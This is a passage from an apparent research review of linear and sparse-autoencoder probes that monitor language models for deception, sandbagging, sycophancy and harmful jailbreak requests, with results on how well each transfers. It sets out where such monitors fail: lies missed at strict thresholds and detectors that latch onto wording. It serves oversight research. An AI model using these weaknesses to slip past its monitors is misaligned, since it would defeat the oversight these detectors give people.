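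Testing on a single new dataset can also give a misleading ranking of methods. In Zhang, Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a variant called IRM-Game did best of three methods when the colour cue was strongly reversed and worst when the cue was closer to how it had been in training. A developer comparing restricted probes should therefore use several test datasets, including some that differ only slightly from the training data.

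### Does the trade exist at all?

Miller and colleagues' *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives some support to the view that models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. If this were always true, a developer could improve the monitor's accuracy on familiar data without restricting it to a few dimensions. The paper compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including new versions of standard image collections and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On most of these shifts, the two accuracies rose together, with a nearly linear relation after rescaling. The relation was weaker in some cases, such as tissue images from other hospitals.

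In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues disputed the general lesson. They found real datasets on which the models that did best on new data were not the best on familiar data, and further gains on familiar data came with losses on new data. They argue that earlier comparisons could miss this because of how researchers selected the models. Models that all come from ordinary training may rely on incidental features to a similar degree, so comparing them mostly measures how good they are in general.

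The two findings can both be right, because the result depends on the kind of shift. When only the style changes, a model that has learned the task better tends to do better everywhere. But when the relation between an incidental feature and the label changes, a model that relies more on that feature can gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere. Li and colleagues saw this while training models with IRM, V-REx and CORAL on datasets with this second kind of shift, called correlation shift. The versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test set.

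Activation monitors face both kinds of shift. A probe trained on short factual lies and tested on longer ones may only need a better estimate of the same direction, in which case restricting it would reduce accuracy without any benefit. But if every lie in the training data follows an instruction, the correlation between lying and obedience reverses when the model lies against instructions. Raw probes may all track obedience, so measuring how much restriction could help in that case requires comparing them with probes that cannot track it.

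### What carries over to frozen activations

A probe is easier to train than the networks in these benchmarks because the language model has already computed the features. The question is whether ordinary training produces good enough features, or whether those features are also dominated by incidental information.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues took image classifiers that relied on cues such as the background, froze everything except the final linear layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. This matched or beat more elaborate methods. The networks had learned the relevant features, but their last layer had put too much weight on the cue.

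*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), by the same three researchers as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that ordinary training often learns sufficient features and that the harder problem is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. Its method adjusts the features of each environment to a common centre and scale, then fits one predictor to all of them. This would reduce the damage from a shift that moves or stretches every activation in a dataset. The developer does not have to choose a small number of directions.

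Both results suggest that a raw-activation probe can be robust if its training data separate the behaviour from incidental features. Evidence from language models supports this, since better training data improved both Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe and Ying and colleagues' joint probe, without any restriction.

A fair comparison should include a raw probe retrained on a few dozen examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. A restricted probe may beat a raw probe trained on the same narrow dataset, yet lose to the retrained one. Developers who already suspect a particular cue can make such examples easily, for instance by rewriting a prompt or adding an honest role-play. Restriction is more likely to help with cues that nobody has thought to counter this way, provided that the retained directions exclude them.

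## Controlled tests of probes limited to a few directions

A developer can keep a dataset's incidental features out of a probe by choosing the probe's directions without looking at that dataset. Mahadik and Skapars do this by having the model play honest and dishonest characters. Yoo and Skapars instead start from the dataset's principal components and try to pick the ones that will transfer.

### Persona coordinates

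For deception, Mahadik and Skapars chose eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They added the model's default assistant as a reference point. Every character answered the same ten questions about disclosing awkward facts, for example what to include in a project handover when earlier decisions look bad. The method then has five steps:

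1. Record the activations at layer 14 of Llama 3.2-3B while the model answers, and average them over the tokens of each answer.
2. Average over all of a character's answers. The result is that character's persona vector.
3. Centre the persona vectors by subtracting their overall mean from each one.
4. Run principal component analysis on the centred vectors and keep the first three directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃.
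5. Reduce each example z in a labelled deception dataset to three numbers, z · u₁, z · u₂ and z · u₃, and train a logistic regression on those.

All the characters answer the same questions, so a probe can hardly separate the two groups by topic, but it can still separate them by speaking style, since a spin doctor and an archivist talk differently.

The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. Mahadik and Skapars built a second set of directions for sycophancy in the same way and tested both kinds of probe on five deception and five sycophancy datasets. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the three-number probes did better than raw-activation probes for most pairs, with the largest gains where the raw probes were weakest. Some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on,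 and transfer also got worse for a few pairs where it had already been good. For sycophancy, the raw probes transferred well within two clusters of datasets but poorly between them, and most of the improvement was between the clusters.

This is the expected trade, but the experiment is too small to measure it well. The test sets have between 22 and 201 examples. With 11 positive and 11 negative examples and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.10, so a 95% interval extends roughly 0.19 in each direction. Even with 201 examples, the interval extends about 0.06 in each direction. Both models were also small by current standards, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

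The raw baseline may have been weak because it used a software library's default L2 penalty, without tuning it or rescaling the activations. Yoo and Skapars rescaled their activations and used a penalty about ten times as strong. A stronger penalty moves a raw probe towards the difference of means and might have narrowed the gap.

Mahadik and Skapars used a random subspace and the principal components of the dataset's own activations as controls. The first tests whether any reduction in dimensions would help, and the second tests whether the characters add anything to ordinary PCA. However, the appendix describes the random subspace as one-dimensional, while the text describes persona probes with three dimensions. The captions of the main charts attribute the deception gains to "PC1" and the sycophancy gains to "PC3", which makes it less clear how many dimensions the persona probes used.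 If the persona probe used three dimensions and the random control used one, beating the control would not show that the persona directions were better chosen.

The appendix also describes an exploratory search through several families of deceptive characters. If transfer results guided that search, the directions contain some information about the test datasets.

### Picking principal components

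Yoo and Skapars kept the source dataset and asked which of its principal components to use. The source was a set of role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B could lie, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses after they removed the ambiguous ones. They computed the top 100 components of the source activations at layer 15 and tested the probes on three other datasets. In the first, the model reports on a trade that used insider information. In the second, it is asked to confirm that it did not use insider information. In the third, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

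| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on source, components picked by a language model | 0.881 | about the same | 0.662 |
| Trained on source, components picked with target labels | 0.929 | about the same | 0.832 |
| Trained on target, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

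The last row shows that the top 100 components contained the signal for all three targets, so the source-trained probe failed because its direction within those components was wrong.

Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find a better set. The search starts with no components and tries adding each of the 100 in turn, training a probe on source data and measuring its AUROC on labelled target data. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most, then repeats until no addition improves the score by more than 0.001. On average, it selected between 8 and 15 components. Final scores came from parts of the target dataset that the search had not used.

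The number of components does not explain the gain. A probe given the same number of components in order of variance matched the greedily selected one only on the second insider-trading dataset, which was easy for every method. It did much worse on the two hard targets. Variance seems to be a poor predictor of which components transfer. Of the 35 components in the three greedy selections, 19 rank below the 50th by variance, about as many as a random draw from the 100 would give.

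The scores of 0.929 and 0.832 are ceilings, because a developer with labelled target data could train on them directly and do slightly better. The results on held-back data are also weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Suppose each component is weakly related to lying in both datasets, but the sign of the relation in one dataset is independent of its sign in the other. About half of the components would then agree in sign by chance. A search with target labels would find them, and they would also work on held-back examples from the same target, because the signs agree throughout that dataset. For a different target, the search would have to select a different half.

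The three published selections contain 13, 7 and 15 components. Five components appear in two of the lists, and none appears in all three. Random lists of the same lengths would share about four. These results give little sign of a common subspace, but they don't rule one out, because a greedy search may choose arbitrarily between nearly equivalent components.

Two simpler rules for choosing components also failed. Choosing the components that the source probe weighted most gave about the same transfer as using every dimension. Choosing those that a *target-trained* probe weighted most worked on the insider-trading reports but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the target classes well and still hurt transfer if source training gives it a weight with the wrong sign or size.

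The language-model method is the only one in the table that both restricts the probe and needs no target labels. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring source examples. They had it describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No rating exceeded 6, and they kept the 19 components rated 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, whereas many low-rated ones track explicit uses of "yes" and "no" or a particular topic.

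On the insider-trading reports, the method closed 78% of the gap between the raw probe and the greedy ceiling. Probes on the 19 highest-variance components and probes on the 81 components the language model did not select both did worse. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters and that someone can make part of that choice in advance. For sandbagging, though, the method closed only 25% of the gap, and its score of 0.662 is too low for a useful monitor. The experiment covers only one model, one layer and one source dataset. It reports no scores on the source dataset, so it cannot show how the restriction affects accuracy on familiar data.

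### A test on larger models

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt the persona method for four models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They used lies the models had produced for Liars' Bench, plus statements made under honest and dishonest instructions.

The tests compared two restricted probes. The first used the published method, which limits the probe to the first three persona components. The second used a single direction, called a contrast, which is the average deceptive persona vector minus the average honest one. A probe on a single direction can learn only a sign, a scale and an offset, so its AUROC is the same whatever the training data, unless the sign flips.

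The published contrast ranked the lies poorly in the dataset where models deny having hazardous knowledge, so Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters: four who deny knowledge they have, three who lack the knowledge and say so, and three who state what they know. The table gives the average transfer at each model's middle layer.

| Features the probe can use | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-3-27B |
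|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Three random directions | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.554 | 0.558 |
| Three published persona components | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.760 | 0.863 |
| Three extended persona components | 0.866 | 0.539 | 0.704 | 0.874 |
| Published contrast | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Extended contrast | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

A probe limited to three random directions did worse than the raw-activation probe on every model and scored close to chance. Using fewer directions therefore does not by itself make a probe more robust. The published three-component probe beat the raw-activation probe on Mistral and Gemma but did worse on Llama and Qwen. The extended contrast beat the raw-activation probe on every model except Qwen.

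On Llama, the raw probe's AUROC averaged 0.983 on its own dataset and 0.732 on the others. The extended contrast averaged 0.916 in both cases, because every training dataset gave it the same sign. Restriction therefore lowered AUROC by 0.067 on familiar data and raised it by 0.184 on unfamiliar data, so it improves the average when more than about 27% of inputs are unfamiliar. These figures are averages over six datasets, so they are of little use for predicting how a monitor would perform under a strict limit on false alarms.

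The raw probe in this comparison was trained on only one kind of lie. When Al Zami and colleagues instead trained a raw probe on five datasets together and tested it on the sixth, it averaged 0.850. Most of its remaining deficit came from the hazardous-knowledge dataset. Without that dataset, the pooled raw probe scored 0.915 and the extended contrast 0.917, a difference too small to matter. The contrast still needs no labelled lies, but a developer with several labelled datasets can get about the same transfer without restricting the probe, except on the hazardous-knowledge dataset.

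### Are these the right directions?

To test whether the contrast works because of the characters' dishonesty or whether any two groups of characters would do, Al Zami and colleagues built contrasts in the same way from randomly chosen characters. Half of these random contrasts had a transfer score below about 0.52, and 97.5% scored below 0.828. The extended contrast scored 0.916, so the choice of characters clearly helped.

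The benefit of the ten added characters is harder to establish. They raised Llama's average over the five Liars' Bench datasets by 0.101, but adding ten random characters to a random contrast raised it by at least that much about one time in six. Excluding the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the best contrast (0.936) came from sycophantic and blunt characters, none of whom was written to be deceptive. Perhaps all these contrasts pick up some general departure from candid speech, which would be useful for a monitor but is not specific to lying.

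A steering experiment gives some evidence that the model uses the direction. The researchers added the extended contrast to Llama's activations in scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. This lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random directions had no such effect. The published contrast reduced disclosure by the same amount, so the effect does not depend on the new characters. However, the steered answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, and a direction for that manner alone might produce the same result.

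A recipe that works on one model can fail on another, as happened with Qwen. The extended contrast's transfer was 0.106 below the raw probe's, and on the hazardous-knowledge dataset it scored 0.187, ranking most honest answers above the lies. Qwen also stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers, compared with 69% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues rewrote the instructions until Qwen reached 69%, but transfer rose only from 0.453 to 0.469, so poor role-playing was not the main cause. Without the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the rebuilt contrast beat the raw probe by 0.674 to 0.608.

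The results also depend on the layer. On Llama, the extended contrast beat the raw probe at all 16 depths tested, but it did so at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. Gemma's score of 0.921 comes from block 31; at block 28 it was 0.425. Excluding the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the published three-component probe on Llama scored 0.888 at layer 20, compared with 0.728 for the raw probe, but at layer 40 the two were almost equal. Al Zami and colleagues had fixed the middle layer in advance, so they did not pick it for its results. However, a developer without labelled examples of unfamiliar lies could not know that it was a good choice for Gemma.

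Good ranking did not lead to high recall. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the extended contrast caught 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 14% on Mistral and 2% on Qwen. A raw probe trained on the honest and dishonest instructions caught 32%, 28%, 13% and 2%, respectively. Restriction therefore helped on Llama and Gemma at this strict threshold, but it still missed more than half of the lies. No detector they tested caught more than 47% on any model.

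An outside competition for lie detectors gave a less favourable result. On eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues had not used for development, the extended contrast averaged 0.705 and the same kind of raw probe averaged 0.784, which would have placed them 11th and 5th among 30 entries. Including the models' written reasoning raised the contrast's average to 0.799. Several of the datasets used models fine-tuned to lie, whose lies may differ from those a model tells in character.

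### Removing the direction for wording

In the hazardous-knowledge dataset, Llama denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies, but in only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. The extended contrast scored 0.912 on the same data.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked only at responses that said exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. On Llama, the three main persona contrasts scored between 0.712 and 0.721. Out of 1,000 random directions, 2.5% scored above 0.733, so the contrasts did no better than the best random directions. The problem was clearest for a contrast built only from the ten new characters. At a threshold set on ordinary answers, it flagged 88% of the lies in the full dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials. On Mistral, the published contrast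 did somewhat better than the random directions, scoring 0.784 against a cutoff of 0.755, so the diagnosis does not hold for every model.

They then built a direction meant to track what the model knows. An AI model wrote 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put the same scripted denial after every question, so the reply's wording could not contribute to the direction. They then averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical denials.

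They could also remove wording from a detector. A wording direction u comes from the average activation over scripted denials minus the average over scripted assertions, scaled to length 1. For a detector with weights w, the corrected weights are

w′ = w − (w · u)u

The new score w′ · x does not change when the activation moves along u. It is the same score you would get by projecting u out of the activations and keeping the old weights.

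| Knowledge direction on Llama | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hazardous-knowledge dataset | 0.865 | 0.349 |
| Identical denials only | 0.793 | 0.792 |

Removing the wording component pushed the detector below chance on the whole dataset, but made almost no difference among identical denials, where the wording does not vary. We would expect both results if the detector had been using wording for the easy cases and something else for the hard ones. Which detector is better depends on deployment. If most denials are lies, the wording cue is useful and removing it substantially reduces accuracy, but if the monitored model often says truthfully that it does not know, the cue produces false alarms.

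The remaining part may not be knowledge, because the lies and honest denials answer different questions. A raw probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.779 on the same set of identical denials, which was not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score. The knowledge direction also scored 0.840 on Mistral, narrowly beat the random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

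Removing a nuisance direction works only if that direction causes the failure. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a separate experiment by Fomin on classifiers for malicious prompts. Leaving one dataset out of training reduced the pooled AUC by 8 to 16 points compared with ordinary cross-validation. Fomin found features that identified which dataset an example came from, but they did not cause the drop. A classifier may not rely on a feature even if it is easy to detect and strongly linked to a dataset, so a developer should check that removing the feature improves scores on new data.

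Moustafa and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection on Liars' Bench to remove directions that predicted *deception* and see how widely the signal was spread. The resulting probe had an average AUROC of 0.47, the same as plain logistic regression. This is evidence about how many directions carry the learned signal, but it does not test the removal of an incidental feature.

### Difference of means and other simple restrictions

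Moustafa and colleagues compared several such probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained each on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested it on four Liars' Bench datasets at two depths. Logistic regression averaged 0.47. Truth2D, which projects activations onto one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negated, averaged 0.48. The difference of means averaged 0.41.

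On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression and Truth2D both averaged 0.50, and the difference of means averaged 0.46. Truth2D's truth-and-polarity plane was designed to fix failures on negated statements. In the Liars' Bench datasets, the models lie under pressure or keep secrets, so there are few negation errors for it to fix.

Probes trained on each target averaged 0.93 on Mistral, but they read the tokens of the follow-up question, so this average is only a loose upper bound for probes that read the original response.

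In theory, the difference of means suits training data that come in matched pairs, because subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the two halves share. It does not cancel a feature that differs between the classes. In the earlier finance-and-cooking example, it weights topic five times as heavily as deception, as the maximum-margin probe does.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared it with logistic regression for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, either averaging over the tokens or using only the last one. The table gives AUROC on unfamiliar data.

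| Behaviour | Logistic, token average | Difference of means, token average | Logistic, last token | Difference of means, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.571 | 0.696 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.774 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| Sycophancy | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.879 |

When the probes averaged over tokens, logistic regression did better than the difference of means on unfamiliar data for all three behaviours and was at least as good on familiar data, so there was no trade-off. When the probes used only the last token, there was a trade-off for deception. The difference of means scored 0.048 lower than logistic regression on familiar data (0.948 against 0.996) and 0.125 higher on unfamiliar data. But logistic regression on the token average did better than either last-token probe. A developer who looked only at the last-token results could mistake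 the benefit of a better pooling method for a benefit of restricting the probe.

For sycophancy, the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. The difference of means also caught more unfamiliar cases there at a 1% false positive rate, 20% compared with 5% for logistic regression. For high-stakes conversations with token averaging, at the same false positive rate, the difference of means caught 40% of familiar cases and 2% of unfamiliar ones, while logistic regression caught 86% and 5%. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer by how well the difference of means did on training data, which if anything slightly favoured it.

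### How many dimensions does a behaviour occupy?

Studies of harmful requests and refusals suggest that the number of directions a behaviour occupies depends on what one counts. If a behaviour occupied a single direction, a developer would only have to find that one.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harmful content, including employment scams and racial hatred. They measured the effective rank of the 55 weight vectors, defined as the smallest number of orthogonal directions that accounts for 95% of their total squared length. The effective rank was 1 in every layer but the second-to-last, which means the probes in those layers all pointed nearly the same way.

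Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to about 0.87, so other directions also contain information about harm.

An effective rank of 1 can also hide differences between the probes. Suppose each of the 55 weight vectors has 5 units along a shared direction and 1 unit along its own direction, and all these directions are at right angles to one another. The shared direction accounts for 25/26 (96%) of the squared length, so the effective rank at 95% is 1. Yet one of the 55 individual directions could be what distinguishes a scam from an ordinary job advert.

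The shared direction may also come partly from the data. Each of the 55 probes learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless Alpaca prompts, so anything peculiar to those Alpaca prompts could appear in all of the probes. A low-rank set of probes can also generalize badly. The combined probes' accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65 on unfamiliar data (other harmful requests and school mathematics problems), depending on which part of the model they read.

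In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that change when a model learns to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reject jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each layer, they then fitted the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones and measured the effective rank of the change. After ordinary fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead, it kept rising through the last layer.

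The direction of largest change predicted refusals well in the later layers. The best of the first 100 directions often came close to the accuracy of a trained probe, though all of them were nearly at right angles to it. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe adds up several safety features. Their count leaves out features that the model had before the training and did not need to change, so it does not include every direction a monitor could use.

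A direction that controls a behaviour may be a poor detector of it. Earlier work found that adding or removing a single difference-of-means direction can switch refusals on and off. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tested whether that direction could separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused. The AUROC was 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B, close to chance on both.

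These findings make it hard to justify any particular number of directions in advance. Ying and colleagues' five orthogonal truth directions were each accurate across domains, so a probe can discard several useful directions and still rank well. But a probe that keeps only one depends completely on that direction working in deployment. With the extended persona contrast, one direction achieved a transfer of 0.916 on Llama, but the same method gave 0.453 on Qwen.

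### Fewer, right or invariant?

The experiments are evidence against the claim that using fewer dimensions helps by itself. Probes limited to three random directions scored near chance on all four large models, and probes limited to small sets of high-variance components failed on Yoo and Skapars' two hard targets.

These tests give qualified support to the claim that the *right* directions help. Directions found through persona contrasts or a language model's descriptions, without target labels, transferred better than a probe trained on one narrow dataset. Neither method includes a way to tell in advance whether it will work on a given model and layer, and either one would have made the monitor worse on Qwen.

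The invariance claim is still open, because none of these studies trained a probe to favour features that behave alike across environments and compared it with ordinary training on the same pooled data. Yoo and Skapars' search comes closest, since it keeps components whose source-trained weights also work on a target. A proper test could choose components using two of their targets and score the probe on the third, though the small overlap between their three selections suggests that this would be difficult. Any such method would also have to beat the pooled raw probe, which on average did about as well as the extended contrast when the hazardous-knowledge dataset was excluded.

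## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoder features

Someone has to write suitable characters for persona contrasts, or pick the principal components that will transfer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of candidate directions, called features, from ordinary text without labels. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, so a probe limited to a few of them might use the concept of deception without relying on the topic or template that accompanied it in training.

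In tests, probes on SAE features usually do slightly worse than raw-activation probes on familiar data, and they seldom do better on new data.

### From an activation to a few features

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. The simplest version turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

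ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the activation, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstructions. The second penalizes the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Newer versions enforce sparsity more directly, for example by keeping only the largest few values (TopK) or zeroing every value below a learned threshold (JumpReLU).

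An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Activations in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, have 3,584 dimensions, while the model's public SAEs have between about 16,000 and 1 million features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 114 are active on an average token. A probe trained on SAE features is therefore low-dimensional only if the developer limits it to a few of them.

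Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, choose these features by how differently they behave in the two classes. For each feature i, they compute

| average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples |

They keep the k features with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and train a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty, which can set some weights to exactly zero. With 16 features from a ReLU autoencoder, the probe's score depends on at most 16 projections of the activation, so the probe is again limited to a few directions.

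A weakness of this procedure is that it chooses features using the source labels. In the earlier finance-and-cooking example, if an SAE had one clean feature for topic and one for deception, the procedure would rank the topic feature first. A probe limited to one feature would then use only topic and could not detect lies, while the raw-activation probe still gives deception some weight.

### A test on 113 datasets

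Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement follows from another. They ran their main tests on the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes improves a developer's toolkit of probing methods. The basic toolkit had five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the process. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single ordinary probe would have favoured SAEs, since one of many will look good by luck.

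With plenty of balanced training data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAE probes to do better when a raw probe was more likely to overfit, so they reduced the training set to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Adding SAE probes still did not improve average performance. In a direct comparison with up to half the training labels flipped at random, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

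On almost every task, accuracy on familiar data rose as the researchers increased the number of features from 1 to 512.

Eight of the tasks also had test data that differed from the training data. In three, the researchers changed the language of the text. In three others, which asked about historical figures, they changed the spelling or format of the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two used existing, harder versions of the grammar and inference tasks. Because validation data resembling the training data cannot be used to choose the best method for such changes, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. Logistic regression generally did better, so the SAE probes lost accuracy on familiar data without gaining robustness.

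The tasks mostly concern the content of a text, and none involves a model deceiving its user. But Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, according to a research update from Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025).

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested SAE probes on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to monitoring. They had expected a sparse probe to generalize better. Harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and a probe with few features would be less able to add up many weak incidental cues.

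The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions. They also made some harmful prompts harmless by changing the task, for instance to counting the words in the text. The shifted test set came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as putting the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the shifted test set.

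The raw-activation probe was almost perfect even on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature did worse, although fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations narrowed the gap. Probes using 2 to 50 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data. With at least five features, they also came close to the raw-activation probe on the shifted data, but a small gap usually remained. The SAE probes did about as well as the raw-activation probe in training but transferred worse, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

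The raw probe did far better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where probes trained on one pair of collections missed almost every harmful request in another. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues' training data included harmless requests with harmful wording, so alarming words alone did not identify a request as harmful. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the collections. Only the harmless collection had contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the classes. Removing these differences helped the raw probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful SAEs were in the project.

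The team concluded that it should put less effort into SAE research, but commenters on the post disputed what the experiment had tested. The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not give better sparse probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, a hypothesis that isn't specific to SAEs. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, in which case an SAE could represent the model's concept correctly and still give a worse probe.

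Neel Nanda, a co-author of the update, replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the decision. He argued that developers want to detect harmful intent, and that a clear gap between the two kinds of probe suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts, whatever the cause.

Marks's objection makes the result more relevant to choosing a monitor. The claim he says the experiment tested is very close to the claim that restricted probes are more robust, and the restricted probes did worse on this task. His objection matters more for people who want to use SAEs to understand a model.

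### Favourable results

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported some of the first encouraging evidence in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they presented as preliminary. They trained classifiers on SAE features or raw activations from synthetic prompts to detect requests related to biological weapons. When they translated the test prompts into other languages or encoded them, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. But on prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better.

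Both classifiers relied on an incidental pattern in the synthetic data, where instructions about academic formatting appeared mostly in harmless prompts. One SAE feature responded to these instructions. Adding such text to harmful prompts made both classifiers label almost all of them harmless. The SAE made the problem easy to find, but using its features did not prevent it.

OpenAI's comparison, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), covered a wider range of tasks: detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary of 512,000 features on GPT-4o's activations, with 64 active on each token. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the conversation and trained probes on about 1,000 of these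 values.

The SAE probes generally beat raw-activation probes on the last token. A "prompted" probe reads the activations after the model has been asked whether the passage contains, say, violence. It did better with little training data and generalized better, but it requires running the model on extra text. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when computation during use is limited and the developer has the resources to train an SAE.

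This recommendation rests mainly on results from familiar data. The researchers also tested whether probes trained on English passages worked on other languages, and whether probes transferred between single messages and multi-turn conversations. Among SAE probes and raw-activation probes that did equally well on familiar data, the SAE probes did worse on new data in two of four cases.

A deployment at the Japanese technology company Rakuten gave a more favourable result. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for detecting personal information generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire built the probes and so had an interest in the outcome, but many monitors face the same shift from synthetic to real data.

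SAE features also gave mixed results for images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on the same categories in other kinds of image. The table shows percentage accuracy for two image models, DINOv2 and CLIP, with and without an SAE.

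| Features | Familiar | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |

The SAE slightly lowered average accuracy on the four shifted datasets, from 67.6% to 66.7% with DINOv2 and from 55.8% to 55.4% with CLIP, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalization. With DINOv2, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets but fell by almost 9 points on artistic images. With a third model, ResNet, the SAE lowered accuracy on every dataset. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the SAE improved accuracy on familiar images, so the overall effect was the reverse of the trade that restriction is supposed to offer. These classifiers could also use every SAE feature,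 so the experiment tests a different way of representing the images more than a limit on what the classifier may use.

### Good features that the search misses

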